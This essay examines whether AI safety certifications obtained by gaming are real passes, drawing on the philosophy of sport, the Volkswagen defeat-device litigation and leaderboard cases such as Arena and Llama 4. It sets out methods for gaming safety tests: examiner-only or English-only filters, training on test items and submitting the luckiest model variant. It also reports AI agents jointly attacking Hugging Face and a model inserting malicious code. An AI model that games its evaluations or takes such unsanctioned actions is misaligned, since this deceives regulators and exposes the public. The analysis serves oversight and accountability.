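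*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

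Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence may well have been true. But a reader who saw only that sentence could not have known how close the estimate was to 2, and might have imagined 1.3.

A second finding, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is easy to confuse with this one. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. That compares the present with the past, whereas the August figure compares research done with AI's help to the same research without it. Because the second finding is about October rather than August, it can't show by itself that the August sentence was false. METR also would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

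Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration, so the August report involved a status as well as a belief. If the July models had already crossed that threshold, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic was right about the danger but wrong about the status, the reverse of an Article 82 case.

Whether the status was wrong depends on the same question of wording as the official's slip. Models could have crossed the threshold in July without anyone announcing it if crossing it means speeding up research enough, but not if they cross it only when Anthropic determines that they have. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold doesn't settle this, because it based the announcement on the models it expected to build.

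Like Hart's player, METR can apply the scoring rule but cannot change the official score, though it can still persuade the scorer to do so. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, along with an updated review, and said it expected the company to revise the public text accordingly.

Outsiders have less evidence than METR. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In the invented country, a student with the transcripts could show that the official count was wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can yet do the same for the August report.

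## Is a pass obtained by gaming a real pass?

The model in the invented country complies with 7 per cent of harmful requests without its filter. Suppose that, to save money, the developer runs the filter only on requests from the designated body's account. In the official test the model complies 14 times out of 2,000, so the body clears it and hospitals buy it. The public then gets harmful replies about ten times as often as the score suggests.

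The score of 0.7 per cent was counted correctly. Someone could still say that the developer hasn't passed, because nobody can pass a test by breaking the rules that define passing. Someone else might ask what evaluators and developers in that country usually tolerate. A lawyer would probably say that the model is cleared until somebody with the authority to revoke the clearance does so.

### Can a cheat win?

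Philosophers of sport have argued for decades about whether a cheater can win a game. In the 1960s and 1970s, Bernard Suits argued that winning a game requires playing it, and that playing it requires obeying its rules. On his view, a chess player who moves a knight illegally while her opponent looks away and then checkmates him has not won. Philosophers call this view the logical incompatibility thesis.

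The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) describes a theory in which a game has a goal that people could reach without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground, and rules that forbid the easy ways of reaching it. Someone who carries the ball to the hole and drops it in has reached the goal but has not won at golf.

The developer's score of 0.7 per cent is like the ball being in the hole. The hard way to get that score is to make the model refuse dangerous requests from anybody. Using a filter that recognises the examiner is like carrying the ball to the hole. On Suits's view, the developer has the score but has not passed.

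But people break rules in almost every game. If every breach ended the game, a false start would end a sprint and a ball hit out would end a tennis match. Defenders of the thesis answer that only some rules define the game, while others set out what happens after a breach, such as a free kick. Graham McFee doubts that this distinction is clear enough. A footballer who handles the ball once to stop a counterattack has committed a foul, but if all the players handled it constantly, they would be playing something closer to handball.

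Craig Lehman's "Can Cheaters Play the Game?" (1981) objects that the thesis doesn't fit how people treat real sport. Baseball pitchers have thrown illegal spitballs for generations, and fans still think they watched a baseball game that somebody won. William J. Morgan defended the rules-only account of games in 1987, and philosophers still disagree about it.

Certification schemes contain the same mixture of rules. A developer that files its paperwork two days late has broken a rule and may owe a fee, but it would be odd to say that its model could no longer pass. So the thesis can't be right about every rule, though it is right about those that make up the X-term, because a model that doesn't meet X doesn't qualify for Y. The remaining question is which rules those are.

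Suits also thought that someone who would cheat whenever she could get away with it isn't really playing, even if the chance never comes up. That may be true of games, which people play for the sake of playing, but the developer's attitude would be a strange condition for a safety certificate. If a developer would have cheated but its model scored 0.7 per cent honestly, the public is as well protected as it would be by a more scrupulous company with the same score.

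### When everybody does it

Fred D'Agostino's "The Ethos of Games" (1981) argues that what counts as playing a game depends on the game's ethos, the set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how people apply its rules. Basketball is officially a non-contact sport, but referees allow a good deal of contact, and players who take advantage of this are still playing basketball.

Applied to AI, this would make a gamed pass real if the people involved accept that kind of gaming. This is sensible for minor gaming. If every developer tidies up its system prompt before a test, and the evaluators know and allow for this, nobody has cheated.

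The standard criticism of D'Agostino's view is that it can't distinguish good conventions from bad ones. If every developer in the country used an examiner-only filter and the designated body did not object, all their passes would be real under this view, but none would be useful to a hospital.

But his view has a limit that helps here, because the convention has to be common ground between the developers and the evaluators. A trick that works only while the evaluators don't know about it can't be part of an understanding with them, however common it is among developers. The developer with the examiner-only filter presumably would not have wanted to describe it in the application.

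John Russell offers another way to handle tricks that the rulebook doesn't mention. In an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn, Louisville's Reddy Mack crossed home plate and then got in the catcher's way, which let a teammate score. The rules prohibited only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a runner. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. Russell thinks he was right, because baseball tests running, batting, throwing and catching, and applying the rule literally would have turned it into a wrestling match.

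An evaluator could reason the same way about the filter. The test exists to estimate how the product behaves with the public, so a product that behaves well only with the examiner has not taken the test. But with this approach, developers learn about the rule after they have broken it. Baseball dealt with this problem by changing the written rule.

### Volkswagen's two modes

The best-documented case of gaming a certification test involves diesel cars. It began with a small road study that West Virginia University did for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, puts the budget at about $69,000 and says luck played a major role.

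For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars over five routes in California, using portable equipment to measure their emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx). These gases damage the lungs and help form smog. Thiruvengadam identifies the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW was at or below the limit except on steep rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit. But when the engineers had the two Volkswagens tested on rollers in a Californian certification laboratory, both easily met the limit, which is about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre in the laboratory, so it produced roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road.

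The road tests started with warm engines, which normally pollute less, so cold starts could not explain the gap. Neither car showed a fault code. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, the Passat's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they met it on flat stretches in cruise control. Thompson and colleagues warned that three cars were too few to support general conclusions about diesels.

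The explanation was in the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint* (2016), the engine computer monitored the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car ran in what Volkswagen called "dyno mode", after the dynamometer, the rollers a car drives on during the test. Otherwise it ran in "road mode", with weaker emission controls, and emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

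Volkswagen's contractor asked for this dual-mode design in November 2006. According to the government, the company sent out an update in about 2014, the year the road study came out, after the emission-control parts in older cars had begun to wear out. The update also used the angle of the steering wheel to recognise a test, which was supposed to make detection more precise and reduce the strain on the parts.

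About 500,000 cars with two-litre engines had the software. About 90,000 more with three-litre engines had a similar version and emitted up to nine times the limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that in January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Bloomberg (2020) reported that by December 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than 30 billion euros.

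### A valid certificate for a different car

Nobody may sell a new car in the United States unless an EPA certificate covers it. The EPA had issued Volkswagen certificates for these models. In its complaint, the government made a neater argument than the claim that the certificates were worthless because Volkswagen had obtained them by deception.

A manufacturer must apply for a certificate for each group of similar cars in each model year. The application must list every device, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. The manufacturer must justify each device and explain why any that weakens the controls is not a "defeat device". The certificate covers only cars that match the application "in all material respects", and each certificate included this condition.

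Volkswagen's applications described the emission controls as they worked in dyno mode and left out road mode, so the cars it sold differed from the cars in the applications. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that Volkswagen's two-litre cars "are not covered by a COC", a certificate of conformity, and made the same claim about the three-litre cars.

On this argument the certificates could be valid, but they covered a car with one mode, which Volkswagen never sold. The sales were therefore illegal from the first day, and the EPA did not need to revoke anything. Failing to disclose the software was enough to make the sales illegal, whatever the car emitted. The complaint treated the defeat device as a further violation.

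Volkswagen settled the civil case, so no judge had to rule on the argument there. It still looks strong because it follows the wording of the regulations. It also reaches Suits's conclusion without relying on his thesis. The cars lacked certification because the regulations made an accurate application part of the X-term, not because cheats can never pass anything. A country could leave that condition out of its car rules.

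The Clean Air Act's *Sec. 7525* helps explain why the government wanted this argument. If tests show that cars covered by a certificate break the standards, the section lets the EPA suspend or revoke the certificate. But that affects only cars that the manufacturer makes afterwards or still has in its possession. Revoking Volkswagen's certificates in 2015 would not have affected the half a million cars that customers were already driving.

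### Void and voidable

Lawyers distinguish these two situations with the terms "void" and "voidable". A void act never had any legal effect, so nobody needs to cancel it. A voidable act has full effect until someone with the right to challenge it gets it set aside. In English law a bigamous marriage is void, but a marriage that someone entered under threats is voidable, so the couple are married until a court annuls it.

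The difference matters most to people who relied on the act in good faith. In *Lewis v Averay*, an English case from 1971, a swindler pretended to be the actor Richard Greene, bought a car with a worthless cheque and sold it to a student who suspected nothing. The court held that the first sale was voidable, so the swindler owned the car when he sold it and the student could keep it. If the first sale had been void, the swindler would never have owned the car, and the student would have lost it to the original owner.

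The hospitals in the invented country are in the same position as the student. Suppose they use the gamed model for a year before a journalist finds the filter. If the clearance was void, they spent that year using an uncleared model, perhaps in breach of their own purchasing rules, even though they had checked that the model was on the register. If the clearance was voidable, they used the model lawfully that year. But the developer also supplied it lawfully, and can keep what it earned unless some other rule takes the money away.

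A country can treat a manufacturer and its customers differently. The American ban applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, so Volkswagen could be liable for selling cars that its certificates didn't cover while the owners went on driving them. In 2017 and 2018 the EPA approved repairs for most of the cars. The same approach would work for the hospitals.

An authority can also cancel a status retroactively. Lance Armstrong was in the record books as the winner of seven Tours de France until 2012, when cycling's governing body stripped him of the titles for doping. Removing him took a decision, but the decision applied to the whole period, and those races now have no official winner.

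Even if the rules don't mention deception, courts may refuse to let a cheat benefit. The English judge Lord Denning said in 1956 that "fraud unravels everything" and that no court judgment or minister's order could be allowed to stand if someone had obtained it by fraud. This suggests that somebody still has to set the decision aside. On that reading, a gamed clearance is voidable, and the lawyer's answer about the invented country is the right default.

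This default is uncomfortable if nobody outside the scheme can bring a challenge. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an environmental association must be able to contest the official approval of a car in court.

### Approved, and still not what the buyer paid for

European courts reached a different result from the one the American government argued for. In the EU, a national authority must grant "type-approval" to a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. EU law also prohibits defeat devices, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

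The EU court first ruled on the definition in December 2020, in a French case against a manufacturer that it called Company X. Agence Europe's *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal* reported that investigators in Paris had found that a device in the company's cars cut NOx by almost 50 per cent during approval tests. The company pointed out that the emission controls sometimes worked just as well on the road. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021) explains that the court still counts a device as a defeat device if it improves the controls during approval tests, even if drivers occasionally get the same benefit. The court also ruled that keeping the engine from ageing or clogging up does not justify such a device.

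The rulings of July 2022 concerned the update Volkswagen issued after the scandal to replace its test-detecting software. The update kept NOx within the limits only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C. Outside that range, exhaust gas recirculation gradually shut down. The German approval authority had examined the update and concluded it was not a defeat device.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022) summarises why the court disagreed. Temperatures below 15°C are normal in Europe, so the update weakened the controls in normal use. A manufacturer could justify the update only if there were no other way to avoid an immediate and dangerous engine failure. Even then, it would be illegal if it weakened the controls for most of the year, because the exception would apply more often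 than the rule.

Austrian buyers asked whether they could cancel their purchases of cars with a prohibited defeat device. The court held that such a car does not conform to the sales contract, although "it is covered by a valid EC type-approval" and may be used on the road. A buyer can reasonably expect a car without such a device. The defect isn't minor, even if the buyer would have bought the car knowing about it, so the buyer can cancel if repair or replacement fails.

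In 2021 an Advocate General, one of the court's advisers, argued that such a car has no accurate certificate of conformity and that nobody should be allowed to sell or register it, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate owner of a rigged car is entitled to ask for cancellation*. This is close to the American argument. The court later reached the same result for the buyers but left the approval in force.

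A defective car can still have a valid approval, because the approval and the contract have different X-terms. The car is approved because an authority granted the approval, but it conforms to the contract only if it has the quality that buyers can reasonably expect. Likewise, a developer in the invented country could hold a valid clearance and still owe its customers refunds.

The case also shows that an official finding may settle little. In *Crossley & Ors v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft & Ors* (2020), about 91,000 owners and lessees argued that the English High Court had to accept the German authority's view that Volkswagen's original software was a defeat device. Before turning to that question, the judge considered the software for himself and ruled that it was a defeat device. Two years later, a ruling went against the update despite the same authority's favourable opinion of it.

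### Must a cheat detect the test?

The software responded to air temperature, not to signs of a test, and the laboratory happened to be warm. Judges disagree about whether this is enough to count as gaming the test.

In July 2026 the English High Court ruled on claims by about 1.6 million people against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and the owner of Peugeot and Citroën. Under the judge's definition, given in Fountain Court's *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx Emissions litigation* (2026), software is a defeat device only if it detects an emissions test and has the objective purpose of making the controls work better in the test than on the road. Only two of 38 allegations succeeded, as Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case* reported. Leigh Day, which represents many of the claimants, complained that the judge had departed from established EU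 case law.

The same disagreement could easily arise over AI. Suppose all 2,000 requests in the official test are in English, and a developer builds a filter that works only in English. The developer explains that filters in other languages block too many innocent questions. The model complies with 14 of the test requests (0.7 per cent), but with about 7 per cent of requests in Portuguese.

This filter doesn't distinguish between examiners and customers, so it would not be a defeat device under the English definition. It probably would be one under the EU court's approach, because speaking Portuguese is as normal as a temperature of 10°C, and the developer's excuse resembles the one about protecting the engine.

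The English definition matches what most people mean by cheating. The wider EU definition covers developers that designed their product around the test, including some that meant no harm. The English definition seems fairer for deciding whom to punish. But a person in Lisbon who gets a nerve-agent recipe is in the same danger whatever the developer intended, so the EU definition is better for deciding whether the product should keep its clearance.

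### Four versions of the 1 per cent rule

Whether the examiner-only filter gets its developer a real clearance depends on how the country has written its rule. The table compares that developer with an honest one whose model also complied 14 times, but whose true rate among the public is 1.2 per cent. The honest developer got a lucky sample of requests.

| The rule clears a model if | Examiner-only filter | Honest but lucky |
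|---|---|---|
| It scores below 1 per cent in the official test | Cleared | Cleared |
| The designated body finds that it scored below 1 per cent | Cleared | Cleared |
| It scores below 1 per cent and matches an accurate, complete application | Never cleared | Cleared |
| It complies with fewer than 1 per cent of the public's harmful requests | Never cleared | Never cleared |

Under either of the top two rules, a gamed pass is as genuine as any other until someone sets it aside. The developer has met the condition for clearance, even if it did so by exploiting a bad rule or deceiving the body that applies the rule.

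The bottom rule, which puts the property itself into the X-term, looks safest but would leave hospitals unable to know for certain whether a model was cleared. Nobody can observe the true rate directly, so the designated body could only give its opinion. The rule also makes no distinction between bad luck and fraud.

Requiring an accurate application avoids both problems, which is presumably why American car regulations require one. Investigators can check whether a filter that the developer shipped appears in the application. But a developer that openly described its examiner-only filter would meet this requirement, so the body also needs the power to refuse certification. The car regulations address this by also banning defeat devices.

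Not every gamed pass is counterfeit. A forged banknote is counterfeit, however good it looks, because the rule for money requires a banknote to have a certain history. The top rule in the table requires only a certain score, so a gamed score that meets it is a real pass under that rule.

Another difference is that a forger prints the note himself, while a developer that games a test gets the real authority to issue a real certificate. A better comparison is what British police call a "fraudulently obtained genuine" passport. The passport office printed it, and it will get through any check of the paper or the chip, but it has one man's photograph and another man's name. The Volkswagen certificates were likewise authentic documents for cars that didn't match them.

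### What AI rules provide

AI law mostly punishes companies for lying and deals with the pass separately. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or a national authority, in reply to a request, risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two. The certificate stays in force until the notified body acts against it.

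The Act requires the body to do this when a system "no longer" meets the requirements. That wording is awkward for a system that never met them, but a court would be unlikely to let a provider keep its certificate on that ground. The requirements also apply to the system directly, so a provider that gamed its assessment would be breaking the law while holding a valid certificate, much like a manufacturer with an approved car and a prohibited device. A consumer who bought the system might be able to argue, as the Austrian drivers did, that it was not what the contract promised. A hospital would need other grounds, because the rule that helped the drivers protects only consumers.

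California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not issue certificates, so there is no pass to cancel when a developer violates it.

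Neither law expressly limits a certificate to products that match an accurate application, as the American car regulations do. European assessors may be able to add such a limit themselves. The AI Act requires a notified body's certificate to state any conditions for its validity, so the body could include the condition that the system customers receive behaves as the provider's technical documentation describes. The certificate would then not cover a system shipped with a filter that works only for examiners.

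## How do developers game tests, evaluators and rules?

A filter that runs only while the examiner is testing is crude, and anyone who inspects the software can find it. Developers can also use less obvious methods, such as influencing the score, the conditions of the test, the claims they make afterwards, or the rule. In Searle's formula, the score belongs to X, the conditions to C and the claims to Y, and the rule joins the three.

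| Part | What a developer in the invented country might do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| X, the test result | Train on the 2,000 requests, or submit the luckiest of ten versions | Chatbot leaderboards, which measure quality and not safety |
| C, the conditions under which the result counts | Submit one product and sell another, pick a lenient tester, or limit what the tester sees | A leaderboard case of mismatched products; for safety tests, arguments about access and funding but no proof of gaming |
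| Y, the status | Advertise a narrow clearance as "certified safe" | Headlines and leaderboard claims |
| The rule | Lobby for an easier limit, or relax its own limit when a model is about to miss it | Published changes to company safety policies, which people interpret differently |

The border between X and the context C depends on how the rule is written. American car regulations made an accurate application part of X, so Volkswagen did not satisfy X when it hid its software. If the rule had required only a score, the same trick would have satisfied X but distorted C.

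Most of the numbers come from leaderboards because outsiders can collect the data. Companies publish much less about how many versions of a model they put through a safety test, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that developers don't game these tests.

### Training on the test

A developer that got hold of the 2,000 requests could train its model to refuse those and little else. The score would fall to nearly zero, while the public would get harmful replies about as often as before. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests in general would also lower the score, but the public would then get fewer harmful replies. An evaluator couldn't tell from the score alone which of these the developer did.

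The best-known measurement of this effect concerns Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena, now Arena), a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed budget and varied the share of training data that came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

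LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is not reliable evidence about a leaderboard with human voters. That objection is fair for claims about the leaderboard, but a safety test with fixed requests and an automatic grader looks much more like ArenaHard than like the Arena.

### Submitting the luckiest version

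A model with a true compliance rate of 1.2 per cent should fail the invented country's test, but it passes about 18 per cent of the time by luck. Suppose the developer makes ten versions, all with that same true rate. It tests each one privately on a fresh set of 2,000 requests and submits only the best result. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − (1 − 0.18)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86.

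So a model that should fail now has an 86 per cent chance of passing. The developer has counted everything correctly, but the version it submits is no safer than the nine it discarded.

Real versions of a model aren't independent, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related versions require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Their calculation concerns leaderboard margins, so it applies only roughly to a pass mark. If each try has an 18 per cent chance of passing, 5 independent tries would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one pass, and 19 would give 98 per cent. Similarity between versions lowers the chance of a pass, but not enough to make the test reliable.

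The Arena let providers test model variants privately and publish only the version they liked. Singh and colleagues examined two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year, and they found none from academic labs.

To see how much luck could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On the usual version of this scale, a lead of *d* points means an expected share of the votes of

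1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so 17 points is a win rate of about 52.4 per cent. LMArena answered that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. It was, but that doesn't settle the matter. Noise is harmless when a provider has to publish whatever score it gets, and becomes a bias when the provider can publish the higher of two.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the bias. LMArena estimated it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It added that any provider may test several variants, and that picking the best one is good because users get a better model. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has its own reputation to protect.

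An eleven-point difference corresponds to a win rate of about 51.6 per cent, which hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot. But when a test has a pass mark, a small amount of luck can turn a fail into a pass. As with the chatbots, if the ten versions really differ in how often they comply, choosing the one that complies least is partly good engineering. An outsider who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of it is due to engineering and how much to luck.

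Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private variants, perhaps at three at a time. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, require neither. Providers can still test several versions and see the results privately. But if a model was tested anonymously before its release, the Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This removes most of the luck. Under the same rule in the invented country, a lucky winner with a true rate of 1.2 per cent would have to pass again on new requests, and would fail 82 per cent of the time.

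### Testing one product and selling another

Meta's Llama 4 launch also produced the clearest case of a developer testing one product and releasing another. According to a reader's comment that Zvi reproduced, Meta's announcement advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The downloadable version was more concise and used fewer emojis. It ranked 32nd on 12 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which warned that the gaps between models were often marginal.

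Meta said in its defence that it experiments with all sorts of versions and that it had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. The Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

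Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on poor terms, and he had said he'd had almost nothing to do with the language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known the details. Still, he was criticising his own employer's results, and the gap between the two versions of Maverick is documented.

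Using different models for different tests would be worse with safety evaluations. Suppose one version complies with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests but often deceives its users, and another is honest but complies with 3 per cent. A developer that reported the better result on each test would appear to have a model that passes both, even though no such model exists.

Arena now requires a provider that wants a score for an early release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

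A report of a safety result also has to state which safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic disclosed this at launch, so it isn't deceiving anyone, but a good score for Fable's safeguards is not evidence about Mythos. On tests of dangerous abilities, a developer wants a *low* score and could get one by giving evaluators a version with few tools or too little time to finish the tasks.

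### Choosing the examiner

Suppose the invented country has two designated bodies, and only the second body's marking guide counts partial refusals as compliance. A model that passes at the first can then fail at the second. If developers can choose, the first body will get most of the business, and the second may reconsider its guide. Credit rating agencies had this problem with mortgage bonds before 2008, when issuers could take their bonds to whichever agency offered the best rating.

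No comparable case is on record for AI safety tests. The two closest episodes, from 2026, involve access and money, and both have innocent explanations.

In September, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relays the report and says this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. American testing organisations did get access. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a second model and that OpenAI might hold one back too.

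A suspicious reader could point to the timing, since in July the institute had caught an earlier model, Mythos 5, trying to slip malicious code into a real software project. Brinsa observes that the institute then had no way to require access to that model's successor.

Anthropic has not explained the decision directly, but it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". This is a plausible reason, because the US government had restricted foreign access to the previous generation in June and Anthropic may not have been free to send the model to London. Anthropic also continued to allow other outside evaluations, and METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release that same month. The British government said the institute continues to work closely with Anthropic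 and others.

There was also no passing status to game, and no law required Anthropic to submit the model. But people lost an independent look at it before its release, which matters whatever the reason.

The other episode began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. METR took no fee, but its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) adds that the model METR used with these credits came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

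OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. Citing intellectual property, it limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

In a footnote to the same report, METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in. It admitted that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions.

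This probably doesn't amount to gaming. Credits pay for computing and can't be spent on salaries, and METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses significant free tokens. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps. The findings were not flattering either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company wanted a third-party assessment and that the assessment also informed its own analysis.

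The arrangement would be more worrying if METR were issuing certificates. An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill to get its next assignment has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks it to be. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who work at the company and go to its Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Working closely with a company threatens evaluators' independence, but keeping them at a distance would make it easier to hide things from them.

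### Claiming more than the test showed

A developer can pass an evaluation honestly and then exaggerate what it covered. If the developer advertises a cleared model as "government-certified safe", a hospital may assume that the model won't leak patient records, which nobody tested. The clearance is still valid, but the developer has claimed a broader status, Y, for the same X.

Journalists can turn a limited claim about safeguards into a claim that a model is safe, without any help from the company. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block some answers about cybersecurity and biology. The Straits Times headlined its report *Anthropic releases 'safe' version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). The newspaper chose the word "safe" and put it in quotation marks, so the headline isn't evidence of false advertising by Anthropic. According to Chow's *US blocks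 foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the US government imposed the block within days of the release, after officials reportedly found ways round the safeguards. It later restored access.

A status granted for one use can also be applied to new ones. Brinsa compares an assistant that drafts emails for a person to review with an agent that can send them, open attachments and run commands on connected systems. Both may use the same model, but a clearance based on the drafting assistant is little evidence that the agent is safe.

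Developers usually exaggerate leaderboard results by claiming to have beaten a rival. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to be statistically meaningful, even assuming the higher-ranked model's developer had tested only one version. The typical gap was about a tenth of what a standard significance test would require. A company that advertises such a lead is reporting a real score, but the score doesn't show that its model is better than the rival's.

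### Writing the rule

Developers help write the rules they will later have to meet. This is often useful, since few people outside the companies know the systems as well. Their influence can also be considerable. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that after Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

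A company that openly argues for a 2 per cent limit is like Rawls's batter proposing that baseball should have four strikes. He is entitled to propose it, and the league can refuse. Lobbying becomes gaming when the company knows something that the regulator doesn't. Suppose a developer's filter works only in English, and the developer persuades the regulator, on grounds of cost, to drop requests in other languages from the test. Every later pass will be valid, and inspectors will find no trick in the software because the developer gamed the rule instead.

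This kind of influence is hard to document. Later drafts of SB 813 removed most of its certificate's legal force, but they don't show who asked for that or why. Changes to a company's own rules are easier to trace.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause.

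It also turned some of the strictest requirements, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Existing safeguards stayed in place. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding.

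Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

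Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. An executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse, and point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

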